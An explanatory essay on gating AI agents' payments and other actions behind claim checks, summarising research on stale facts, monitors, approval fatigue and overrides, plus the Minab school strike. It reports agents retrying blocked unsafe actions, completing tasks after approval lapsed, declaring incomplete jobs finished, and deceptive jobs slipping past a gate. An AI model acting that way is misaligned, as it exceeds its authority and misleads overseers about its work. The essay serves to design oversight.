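Trust in a machine is often justified. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming that the drug, dose and patient match the order. The scanner makes an exact comparison every time. But it can't detect that the doctor should have changed the order yesterday, and staff make mistakes if they assume it can. A payment screen should therefore show what the software compared and when, for example "Receiving bank matched the name, 3 December", because a clerk can't judge a check from the word "verified" alone.

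People may also have too much to check. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne, who worries that there will be so much to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Stewart expects AI agents to do more of the checking themselves. If they do, it will matter whether they notice when a fact needs checking.

### Whether AI models notice outdated facts

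The STALE benchmark, which includes the example of the cyclist who breaks a leg, asks three kinds of question about each of its 400 scenarios. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds. A loaded question assumes it does, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A planning question, such as a request for help with the week's commute, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

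The table averages the results Chao and colleagues reported in May 2026 for changes stated about the same fact and changes a model had to infer from another fact.

| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Planning question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
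| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Newer models may well score higher, but the gap between the first two columns shows why the phrasing of a request matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually went along with it when the question assumed it. That is close to what happens in a primed check. So the gate should include the question "Which account does this supplier use now?" before anyone tells the agent to pay the usual one.

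Search alone doesn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories. It found the new evidence for 77.5% of the loaded questions but still answered 99% of those incorrectly. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often also retrieved the old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

When CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, stores new information, it looks for older memories that the information might affect, including indirectly, and marks them as active, stale or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains on both direct and loaded questions. With CUPMEM, the model still answered only 37.5% of the planning questions correctly, and these are the closest to an agent's ordinary work.

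### Agents with two checks to spend

An agent that hasn't been told about a change can only find out by looking something up, and it can't look up everything. In experiments in August 2026, Nakayashiki gave models six stored memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two.

One memory concerns a targeted discount that was prohibited in a record from day 31, which showed that it had hurt customer retention. A newer record withdrew the prohibition on day 68, but nobody updated the memory. The agent chooses its two look-ups on day 76. On day 79 a competitor cuts prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent decides what to do. Looking up the discount always brings up the newer record, so the agent can miss the correction only if it uses both look-ups on other things.

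The six Claude and GPT models looked up the discount in about a fifth of trials. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition in that memory with neutral text, the models looked it up in 66.9%. A memory that states a firm limit may look settled, but the experiments don't establish why the models skipped the lookup.

The models still followed the prohibition about three-quarters of the time after it had lapsed. They acted on the newer record in all 32 trials where they chose to look up the discount, but in only two of the 118 where they did not.

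Redirecting one of the two look-ups to the discount also improved results in later runs. The table shows how many decisions matched the current record.

| Run | Models chose both look-ups | One look-up redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, original wording | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Same models, new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Same models, choosing a vendor | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
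| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The vendor scenario at first showed a smaller improvement, to 130 of 150, because its text included a contract deadline that conflicted with the other records. The table shows the corrected run. Redirecting a look-up to some other memory made little difference, as did looking up the discount while the prohibition was still in force. The improvement therefore seems to come from the newer record's contents.

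The models also neglected the discount more when they had fewer look-ups. With one look-up, they chose the discount 5.3% of the time. With two, they chose it 17.0% of the time, about half as often as random choice would have. With four, they chose it 88.7% of the time, more often than chance.

A one-sentence instruction changed which memories the models looked up. In a store with three memories that stated limits, only one of them stale, Nakayashiki told the models to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling the models to prefer the oldest memories had no effect. With two look-ups, the models found the stale limit 99.7% of the time, compared with the two-thirds expected from choosing at random among the three limits. With one look-up, they found it 43.7% of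 the time, not far above the 33% expected by chance.

The scenario favors the rule because the stale limit always applied to the tempting option. In a memory store with hundreds of limits, most of them current, an agent following the rule might use up its whole allowance confirming limits that still hold. The experiments used only six memories and two scripted business settings, and they don't show how often limits lapse unnoticed in practice.

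Paying invoices differs in another way. The models relied on a prohibition that had lapsed, so the business missed an opportunity. The pump firm's old account number allows money to go out and states no limit, so the one-sentence rule wouldn't prompt an agent to check it. An accounts department would need a different sentence, perhaps "first check the facts that determine who receives the money", and would have to test whether it worked.

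### Using a cheap check to decide when to make a costly one

A company that can't telephone every supplier might use an automatic service that compares the name on an account with the payee's, which costs much less than a call but is less conclusive. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out how to combine a weak check like this with a strong one. They wrote about checking AI-generated answers, but the reasoning also applies here.

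Suppose the weak check returns a score w, the chance that the account number is correct. Compared with knowing the truth for free, each choice has an expected extra cost:

- paying costs (1 − w)(θ − κ), because the number may be false
- holding costs wκ, because the number may be correct
- calling costs c, if the call is always right.

The company should choose whichever is smallest. This gives two thresholds for w. The company should hold the payment below the lower one, pay above the upper one and call in between. With the earlier values of $5 for a call and $200 for a hold, it should hold any payment if w is below 2.5%. It should pay a $1,000 invoice without a call if w is above 99.4%, but a $40,000 invoice only if w is above 99.987%. Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds are optimal in general, provided the weak check is calibrated.

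A *calibrated* check gives scores that match how often accounts are correct, so 90% of the accounts it scores 0.9 are correct. The check also needs to be *sharp*, meaning that it often gives scores close to 0 or 1. If 2% of accounts were false, a service that scored every account 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would never distinguish one account from another.

If a company calls only about doubtful cases, its calls can't reveal false accounts that pass the automatic comparison. Thieves could learn to open accounts in names that pass, and the company would get no evidence from its calls that the thresholds needed changing. Kiyani and colleagues therefore make the strong check at random in a small share of the cases that the weak check would have settled, and use the results to adjust the thresholds. If the company called about a random one in fifty of the cleared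 accounts, each false account it found would represent roughly fifty among all those cleared.

The method keeps two error rates close to chosen targets, within a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate, and assumes nothing about the quality of the weak check. The first rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts without a strong check, and the second is the share of right answers that it rejects. If 1,000 payments included 20 false numbers, a 5% target for the first rate would let about one through.

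In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% when every step got the strong check, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The combined method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. At two strong checks per problem, the method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 63.5% at 2.8.

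The mathematics assumes that the strong check is always right, but a check by telephone can give the wrong answer. The error rates are also averages over all cases, so the method could meet its targets while doing badly on the few very large invoices. A company would do better to set separate thresholds for those invoices.

### Which rules ordinary code can check

The checks that take the least effort are often a few lines of ordinary code. Code can check whether an invoice matches the order total, but not whether a supplier's explanation for a price rise is adequate. Somebody has to sort the conditions an agent must meet into those that code can settle and those that need judgement, and may be tempted to give this job to a language model.

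In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested four models on 832 conditions. These included conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, the EU AI Act, and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o classed 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement as suitable for code, the lowest share of the four models, but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules, the highest share. Wrongly sending a condition to code is dangerous because nobody reviews it afterwards, whereas sending a simple condition to a human or a model only wastes time.

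The credit agent's rules probably misled the models because they look mechanical. Under one rule, the agent must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Code can easily read that field, but the agent writes it, so the code would only confirm what the agent had recorded. Such a check fails the first of the four properties.

The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the credit agent's rules, classing 92% of the judgement conditions as suitable for code. There were only 24 such conditions, all from one agent, so the percentages are rough. The correct answers for the regulatory text also came partly from a language model.

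### When one model may check another

Elena Kvochko, who runs Trustguard AI, compares a good arrangement to a newsroom, with one agent as the writer and another as an editor whose only job is to find mistakes. Kvochko recommends using separate systems, telling Oreskovic, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." But separate systems can still make the same mistakes.

Rhodes measured this by keeping only the conditions that all four models considered suitable for code. On the regulatory text, where the models leaned in different directions, 97% of these really were suitable. On the credit agent's rules, where all four leaned the same way, 83% were, compared with 67% of the whole set. The models came from three companies, so buying from different suppliers didn't make their errors independent.

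Adding another model as a referee didn't help. Rhodes generated code for each condition and accepted it if its verdicts matched the referee's. Code that matched in practice cases usually matched in new ones too, but this agreement was almost no indication of whether the condition was suitable for code. The referee seemed to miss the same things as the models it was judging.

Rhodes then tested the code directly. The code had to read fields that the agent can't write, change its verdict when somebody altered a value it read, and keep its verdict when somebody reworded the record. These tests, which resemble the first and fourth properties of a check, rejected five of the seven conditions that the four models had wrongly passed. They also rejected many good conditions, and cut the share that code could take over from 56.2% to 27.4%. The tests can't establish the third property. For one of the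 agent's obligations, the code that passed covered only one of three parts.

Models' errors can coincide for two main reasons. They may read the same source, such as a supplier file with a false account number, or they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. Suppose three models each make an error in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. But if a shared source misleads all of them in 2% of cases, all three will be wrong at least once in 50.

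A second model is a reasonable check on work that it can redo from the original evidence. It could read the scanned invoice without seeing the agent's answer and report the sum due, which would probably catch a misread digit. But it can't confirm from the same files who owns the bank account, however confident it sounds. It would need new evidence, for example from querying the receiving bank, and the confirmation would then come from the bank's reply.

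A company can measure how far two models' errors overlap. It could plant 200 known errors in a test copy of its invoices, including outdated facts as well as typing mistakes, and count how many of the first model's misses the second model catches. If the first misses 20 and the second catches 15 of them, the second is probably worth its cost. If it catches only two, the company would do better to spend the money on telephone calls.

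## Holding an action until its claims are cleared

A check is useful only if the action waits for the result. The officers who arrested Herring didn't wait. For payments, the gate enforces the wait by sitting between the agent that proposes a payment and the software that sends the money. The agent must have no other way to pay.

### The gate step by step

Wang and colleagues use their gate only for actions that change something outside the agent, such as payments. Searching the supplier file or drafting a letter can skip it.

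1. Receive the exact payment, with its payee, account number, sum, invoice and order, and freeze it so the agent can't alter it later.
2. Load the material claims for this kind of payment. If nobody has drawn up a list, hold the payment.
3. Look up each claim's owner. If the role is vacant and has no deputy, hold the payment and tell the action owner.
4. Add up the money at stake on each claim, including other payments that will rely on it before anyone would notice an error.
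5. Compare the age of the last check with the shelf life for that amount, and look for open doubts. A claim passes if its check is recent enough and nobody has recorded a doubt.
6. Send every other claim to its owner with a question and a deadline. The owner can answer "true", "false" or "can't tell".
7. Reject the payment if any claim is false, and give the agent the reason. If a claim is still unresolved at the deadline, hold the payment and escalate it to the action owner.
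8. If every claim has passed, read the records once more at the moment of payment, and pay only if the facts still hold.

*StateMirror* (2026), which studies coding agents, similarly defines a faulty action as one that assumes at least one fact that is false in the current state. Checking the format of a request won't reveal this. For example, a request to pay into a closed bank account can still contain a valid account number. *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that a request can fit the required format even when nothing the agent has learned so far supports it.

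### One invoice through the gate

On Thursday 3 December 2026, the agent proposes to pay the pump firm $40,000, to the account ending 4471. The details below are invented.

| Claim | Owner | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the firm | Anna Whitlock | April call has expired, rumour of a new bank still open | Check |
| The pumps arrived | Warehouse manager | All ten crates counted on 2 December | Pass |
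| The price was agreed | Buyer | Compared with the contract on 1 December | Pass |
| The approver had authority | Finance officer | No job change, limit of $50,000 | Pass |
| Nobody has paid this invoice | Ledger accountant | Ledger matched to bank statements on 2 December | Pass |

While the rumour is unresolved, there is about a one in four chance that the account number is false, and one call confirming it isn't enough for a payment this large. The gate therefore sends Whitlock's office a request for two independent confirmations by 4 p.m. Priya Nair rings the phone number in the 2020 contract and asks which account to pay. The firm gives her an account ending 8816, at a different bank.

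The gate rejects the payment and gives the agent the reason. Whitlock creates a record for the new account, and the software follows the links from the old record to everything else that used it. When the agent proposes the payment again, to 8816, the gate starts from step 1. The new number came from Nair's call, so the gate requires separate confirmation. The new bank confirms the name on the account, a second person approves the change to the supplier file, and the payment goes out at 3:40 p.m.

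### When the owner does not answer

An unanswered request to clear a claim shouldn't count as approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if the review server returns no verdict on an action, the software denies it. At the pump company, if neither Whitlock nor her deputy had answered by 4 p.m., the payments manager would learn that the payment was on hold, and why.

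Holding an action works well for payments but can do harm elsewhere. If a benefits system is about to cut a family's income, a hold lets the family keep receiving the money while someone checks the facts. If a factory system is about to shut down an overheating pump, waiting for the sensor's owner to answer could destroy the pump. The organisation should choose a default for each kind of action in advance, favouring the one whose mistakes people can undo.

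The gate also has to handle an agent that tries again after being blocked. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) blocked actions by four small open models after a change had made those actions unsafe, and varied the message each model received.

| What the message contained | Models that tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
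| The record's version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

When the gate blocks a payment, "account 4471 no longer belongs to the supplier" is a much better message than "payment blocked". The gate would stop a second attempt anyway, but repeated attempts can take up staff time.

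### Between the check and the payment

Suppose Nair had confirmed the old account at noon and the payment was due to go out in Friday's batch. If Whitlock corrected the record on Thursday afternoon, the batch could still contain the old account number. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Zheng and colleagues made changes in this gap, using a real database and sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

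| What the software did | Unsafe operations, share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Checked the facts, then acted as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Acted only if nothing in the database had changed | 0% | 100% |
| Acted only if the record's version number was the same | 0% | 80% |
| Checked the facts and acted in a single step | 0% | 0% |

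Checking first gave no protection when the change came just after the check. When changes arrived at random times, this method was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, presumably because the action followed the check almost immediately. A company that checks on Thursday and pays on Friday leaves a far longer gap between the two.

Step 8 of the gate corresponds to the last row. The payment software tests the facts and commits the payment in one operation that no other change can interrupt. It tests particular facts rather than the record's version, because a version test would stop the payment even if somebody had only corrected a fax number.

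The single-step check covers only the facts on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested it against five dangers not on the list, such as an expired approval, and it missed them every time. The cruder version test caught three of the five. When the missing fact was in another table, adding it to the check wasn't enough, because the check could still miss a change in progress. The researchers had to make both programs lock the same record before acting.

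The gate must also keep its own record of what it checked. When the agent supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe operations, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had been shown. When the system used its own record, no decisions led to unsafe operations.

Sometimes one system records an approval and another makes the payment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the approval system issue an expiring pass for one exact action. The system that carries out the action uses up the pass in the same step. If somebody withdraws the approval, an unused pass can remain valid until it expires, so passes should expire quickly.

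Agents often fail to notice such changes unless they are told. Santos-Grueiro ran 36 tests per model in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed during the task without the agent being told. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task without authority in 25 tests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents were sent a notice of the change, these numbers fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Sonnet 5.5. When they were instead given a tool for looking up the status, the numbers fell to two for GPT-5.6 Sol but only to 22 for Sonnet 5.5, which seldom used it. Notifying the agent of a change is therefore safer than relying on it to check.

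None of these methods would detect that the pump firm had closed its account an hour after the call. The company can only shorten the wait or have the receiving bank compare the name when the payment arrives.

### What an override must record

Suppose instead that nobody at the pump firm answers the phone on Thursday. The firm won't release a spare part for a flooded plant until it receives its $40,000, and each day of delay costs $30,000. The payments manager may reasonably decide to pay before the check is finished.

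| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Marcus Bell, payments manager, with the finance director's agreement |
| What the gate found | Account check expired, rumour of a new bank unresolved |
| Reason | Plant flooded, delay costs $30,000 a day |
| Scope | One payment of $40,000 to account 4471 for this invoice |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on 3 December, or as soon as Bell uses it |
| Follow-up | Whitlock to complete the check by noon on 4 December |

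The reason should include a figure. With a one in four chance that the number is false, paying has an expected loss of about $10,000, so the override makes sense only if the delay would cost more than that. Bell needs the finance director's agreement because the company judges him on paying promptly.

An override's scope and expiry deserve as much care as the name on it. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running the approved program with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. An override that reads only "pay the pump firm" could fail in the same ways, because it states neither scope nor expiry.

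Someone who overrides a hold accepts the risk for one payment, so the override must not reset the date of the last check. An override also should not apply to a claim that the owner has found to be false, because Bell can decide to risk paying an unconfirmed account but has no good reason to pay one that the firm has disowned.

### What commercial agents ask before acting

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software through the screen, divides risky actions into three groups. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a financial transaction. Permission in the original request can be enough for uploading a file or logging in to a site. When the agent asks, it should explain the action, the risk and how it will use the data.

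Users can set how often ChatGPT asks for approval before using connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though not every account or app offers them all. The approval card describes the app and the proposed action.

A prompt of this kind for the pump invoice might read "Pay $40,000 to the account ending 4471?" The payments manager can say whether the company wants to pay the firm, but can't tell from the question that the last check was in April or that a buyer has heard a rumour. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent must never guess sensitive data and may use only values that the user has provided or authorised. An account number from an authorised supplier file satisfies that rule even if it is six years out of date.

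Claude Code's automatic reviewer also deals mainly with permission. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, reach unfamiliar systems, or seem to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes some checks of current facts. The reviewer receives the current state of the files before a command runs that could discard unsaved changes to code, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the user's machine.

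Those facts are easy to look up because software can read them directly. The prompt for the pump invoice could at least add "last confirmed 14 April, doubt open since 3 November".

### Whether an action can run as written

Before an action runs, software can settle some questions without asking anyone. Althoubi (2026) tested such a check in *Look Before You Leap* on 9,930 computer commands, about a fifth of which were valid. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

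Some parts of the check were much more reliable than others. Testing whether the program existed and the command was well formed caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from comparing a command's options with an incomplete list taken from help pages. When the software skipped the most ambiguous options, false alarms fell to 7.0% without reducing the number of errors caught. Althoubi suggests letting the exact tests block a command and having the others only issue a warning.

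Althoubi also tested edits to program files. If an edit was written as "replace lines 40 to 52" and the file had since shifted by one line, the software changed the wrong lines and reported success in 99.1% of cases. If the edit included the text to replace and required an exact match, it either worked or visibly failed. Payment instructions can use the same kind of check. An instruction to pay "supplier 212" may pay the wrong firm after somebody renumbers the supplier list, but if it also includes the firm's name and account number, it will fail to match.

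A stricter matching rule, which refused whenever the right place was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) reduces this choice to one number. An AI model judges whether a step should run now, and the software blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a set level. Lowering that level blocks more bad steps but also more good ones.

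Althoubi's check establishes only that an action can run as written. A well-formed payment to a thief would pass.

### MATRIX and the difference between correct and governed work

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built MATRIX, a software gate that covers a whole piece of work. It records which rules and facts a decision relied on, what evidence shows that each task is finished, and which work depends on a rule that later changes. Salas calls work *governed* if all three records are sound, whether or not the outcome is correct. For example, a payment of the right sum to the right firm is correct but ungoverned if the agent relied on an expired waiver.

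The first test used five invented scenarios, each run three times. An agent that searched the documents directly chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited a document that had no authority over the case. One version of MATRIX, in which a model separately judged which documents applied, also chose correctly every time and cited no such documents. It used 36 model calls, compared with 30 for the direct agent. Another version, which applied this step to every case, still relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs.

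In the second test, an agent had to complete six tasks to take on a new vendor, and one task lacked the required evidence. The agent reviewed its own plan and then declared the whole job finished in all three runs. MATRIX kept the job open, identified the missing evidence, and accepted the task only after a corrected document passed an independent check. If the agent runs out of retries, MATRIX escalates the case.

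The third test changed a privacy rule after the agent had finished all six tasks, and the change affected one of them. An agent without dependency records repeated all six tasks, while MATRIX repeated only the affected one. Both methods ended with up-to-date work. The totals over three runs were 18 repeated tasks and 3, but every run used the same scenario, so the result amounts to a single comparison of six tasks with one. There would be no saving if a change affected every task. The test itself also supplied notice that the rule had changed.

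Salas also made MATRIX escalate any case that lacked a required kind of authority. In 12 runs where one was missing, the model never proposed to escalate, but MATRIX escalated every time. It escalated none of the 120 runs with complete cases, but Salas had written both the cases and the rule.

The rule failed on cases prepared separately. AI agents that took no part in writing the rule assembled 30 sets of documents, and other agents judged which were complete. MATRIX caught all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a gate that blocks everything. The reviewers had disagreed about four of the sets, so some labels are uncertain, but hardly enough to explain why MATRIX let nothing through. In a later trial of 40 sets, after a repair, it again caught all 20 incomplete sets but let through only three of the 20 complete ones.

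The software had applied its rule correctly, but the rule didn't fit documents that other people might write. Similarly, a payment gate that requires a signed paper delivery note would hold every invoice from a supplier whose drivers collect signatures on a tablet. The company should first run a new gate for a month without letting it stop payments, and count the correct payments it would have held.

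When a long history had to fit into a short summary, an agent recovered the sources behind a correction in at most seven of 40 runs, compared with all 40 when it used MATRIX's records. A later test found no advantage. In a separate trial, two of three deceptive jobs got through because a revised answer from the model skipped the final check. Salas has since fixed this, but the failure is a good reason to test a gate on the second attempt as well as the first.

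MATRIX has not yet been tested on a real company's work. Salas says the next study should use rules, documents and judgements from people who didn't design the software, and should measure false blocks and the time people spend on reviews.

### How a gate decays

A gate that works in its first month can become a formality within a year. The table lists common causes, each with a remedy and something to measure.

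| Cause | Countermeasure | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | Match the number of checks to the staff available | Questions per owner each week, and share of correct payments held |
| Routine approvals | Plant false claims among the real ones | Share of planted claims caught |
| Payments split to stay under the threshold | Add up all payments that rely on the same claim | Payments just below the threshold compared with just above |
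| Blanket waivers under time pressure | Limit each override to one payment and a few hours | Overrides per 100 held payments, and the money paid under them |
| Owners who leave or stop answering | Reassign claims automatically and send test questions | Share of material claims with an owner or deputy who replies in time |

Calling about all 1,000 payments in the month described earlier would take roughly four times as many calls as Whitlock's staff can make. Even if they called only about payments above $979, most alarms would be false. Staff should know this in advance, or they may conclude after a few false alarms that the gate is broken.

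Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Many of those requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading them. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

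Anthropic was promoting that reviewer, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so people may do better in real work. The decline within a session is still a strong argument for asking less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something larger.

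A company can copy the experiment by planting 20 false account numbers among a quarter's checks, with the payments disabled. A careful department whose calls are 95% reliable would catch about 19. If a department catches only three, its approvals mean very little.

Splitting isn't always deliberate. In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that a person can approve every step an agent takes without approving the outcome. An agent might divide a large order into small payments because the supplier's website has a spending limit. Adding up payments by claim catches splitting whatever the motive. To detect split payments that still get through, the company can compare the number of payments in the $80 below the threshold with the number in the $80 above it. If there are 60 in the lower band and 12 in the upper, someone should review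 the 60 payments in the lower band.

People waive a gate more often when it interrupts their work. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores standing permissions broad enough to let any code run. A payment gate can similarly ignore any override that doesn't name a particular payment.

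A falling override rate may mean that the gate has improved, or that people are bypassing it. The company can tell which by comparing its bank statements with the gate's log, since every payment should appear in both.

It should also count harm across the whole process. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the gate let no harmful action through in the cases used to score it, but 7.03% of all cases still ended in harm. Most of that harm probably came from the cases left out of the scoring, in which the agent had chosen the wrong action from the start. A company could, for example, pay the right account for pumps that nobody needed.

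## Three failures traced to unowned or unchecked facts

In February 2026, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in Iran that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare department demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people because its software had estimated their fortnightly earnings from annual totals. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, mostly without any staff member looking at the case. The same questions apply to all three: what was the false claim, who owned it, what should have triggered a check, why did nothing stop the action, and would a named owner or a gate have helped?

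### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. AI software helped assemble the target list, but people approved the strike.

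The Pentagon has still not released its own account. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Both chambers of Congress had draft provisions to force its release.

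Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN and to Bloomberg, whose articles the Los Angeles Times carried. In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators asked for the full investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat, but they took their list of failures from the same press reports. Several other outlets also relied on those reports, so the number of articles describing a failure is a poor guide to how many people have confirmed it.

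The claim that the building belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was false, but it had once been true. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

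In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The compound could be a military base even if the school building was not part of it, and the building's status is what matters if the missile was aimed at the building. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound explained the damage.

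### The analyst's note and the missing owner

The official source for US targeting data is MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the database, and military commanders are responsible for the decision to strike, but none of the published accounts identifies a person who was responsible for the entry on this building.

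In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and entered a remark in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the tool was not linked to MIDB and that the remark never reached commanders. The same building came up for review several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst told one other person.

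In a letter of 24 July, Kaine (2026), a senator from Virginia, asked the Defense Secretary how analysts formally report a concern about a target, and what procedure then leads to a review. If the entry had had a claim owner, the analyst would have sent the remark to that person, who would have had to resolve it and write down the result.

Kaine also wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If so, the reviews may have done harm by making an outdated claim look recently checked. A reviewer who compares an entry with the imagery already attached to it is like the clerk who rereads the form from 2020. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years.

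### Warnings that did not hold the target

The entry's age did produce a warning. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date and "needed to be re-vetted" (CNN's wording, as quoted by Common Dreams). They approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

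So the targeting system warned commanders about old information but let them continue without checking it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were inside the software used to develop targets, and that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began. If a large share of the Iranian entries carried the same alert, commanders could have learned little from it about which entries were wrong. That would help explain why they ignored it, but it would also have been a reason to check the entries again.

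US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation said that preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, but that much of this work now took several minutes with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that planners can also use AI tools in Maven, such as Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate lists from the database. A former senior defence official told Lowell that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it may not get another review until planners consider a strike. Waiting until then is a sensible way to save effort, provided the later review always happens.

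The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides.

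Palantir may be right about its contract, but that wouldn't have helped the staff who misunderstood it. "Maven will warn us if this is out of date" was an unstated material claim, and people who believed it had less reason to check. Someone in Centcom needed to own and test that claim, for example by planting a few outdated entries and seeing whether Maven flagged them.

Two further checks might have caught the error, and both were optional. In the first, target vetting, officials reassess the intelligence behind a target, including new images and any disagreement about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the operation, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it remains unclear whether anyone started this particular process.

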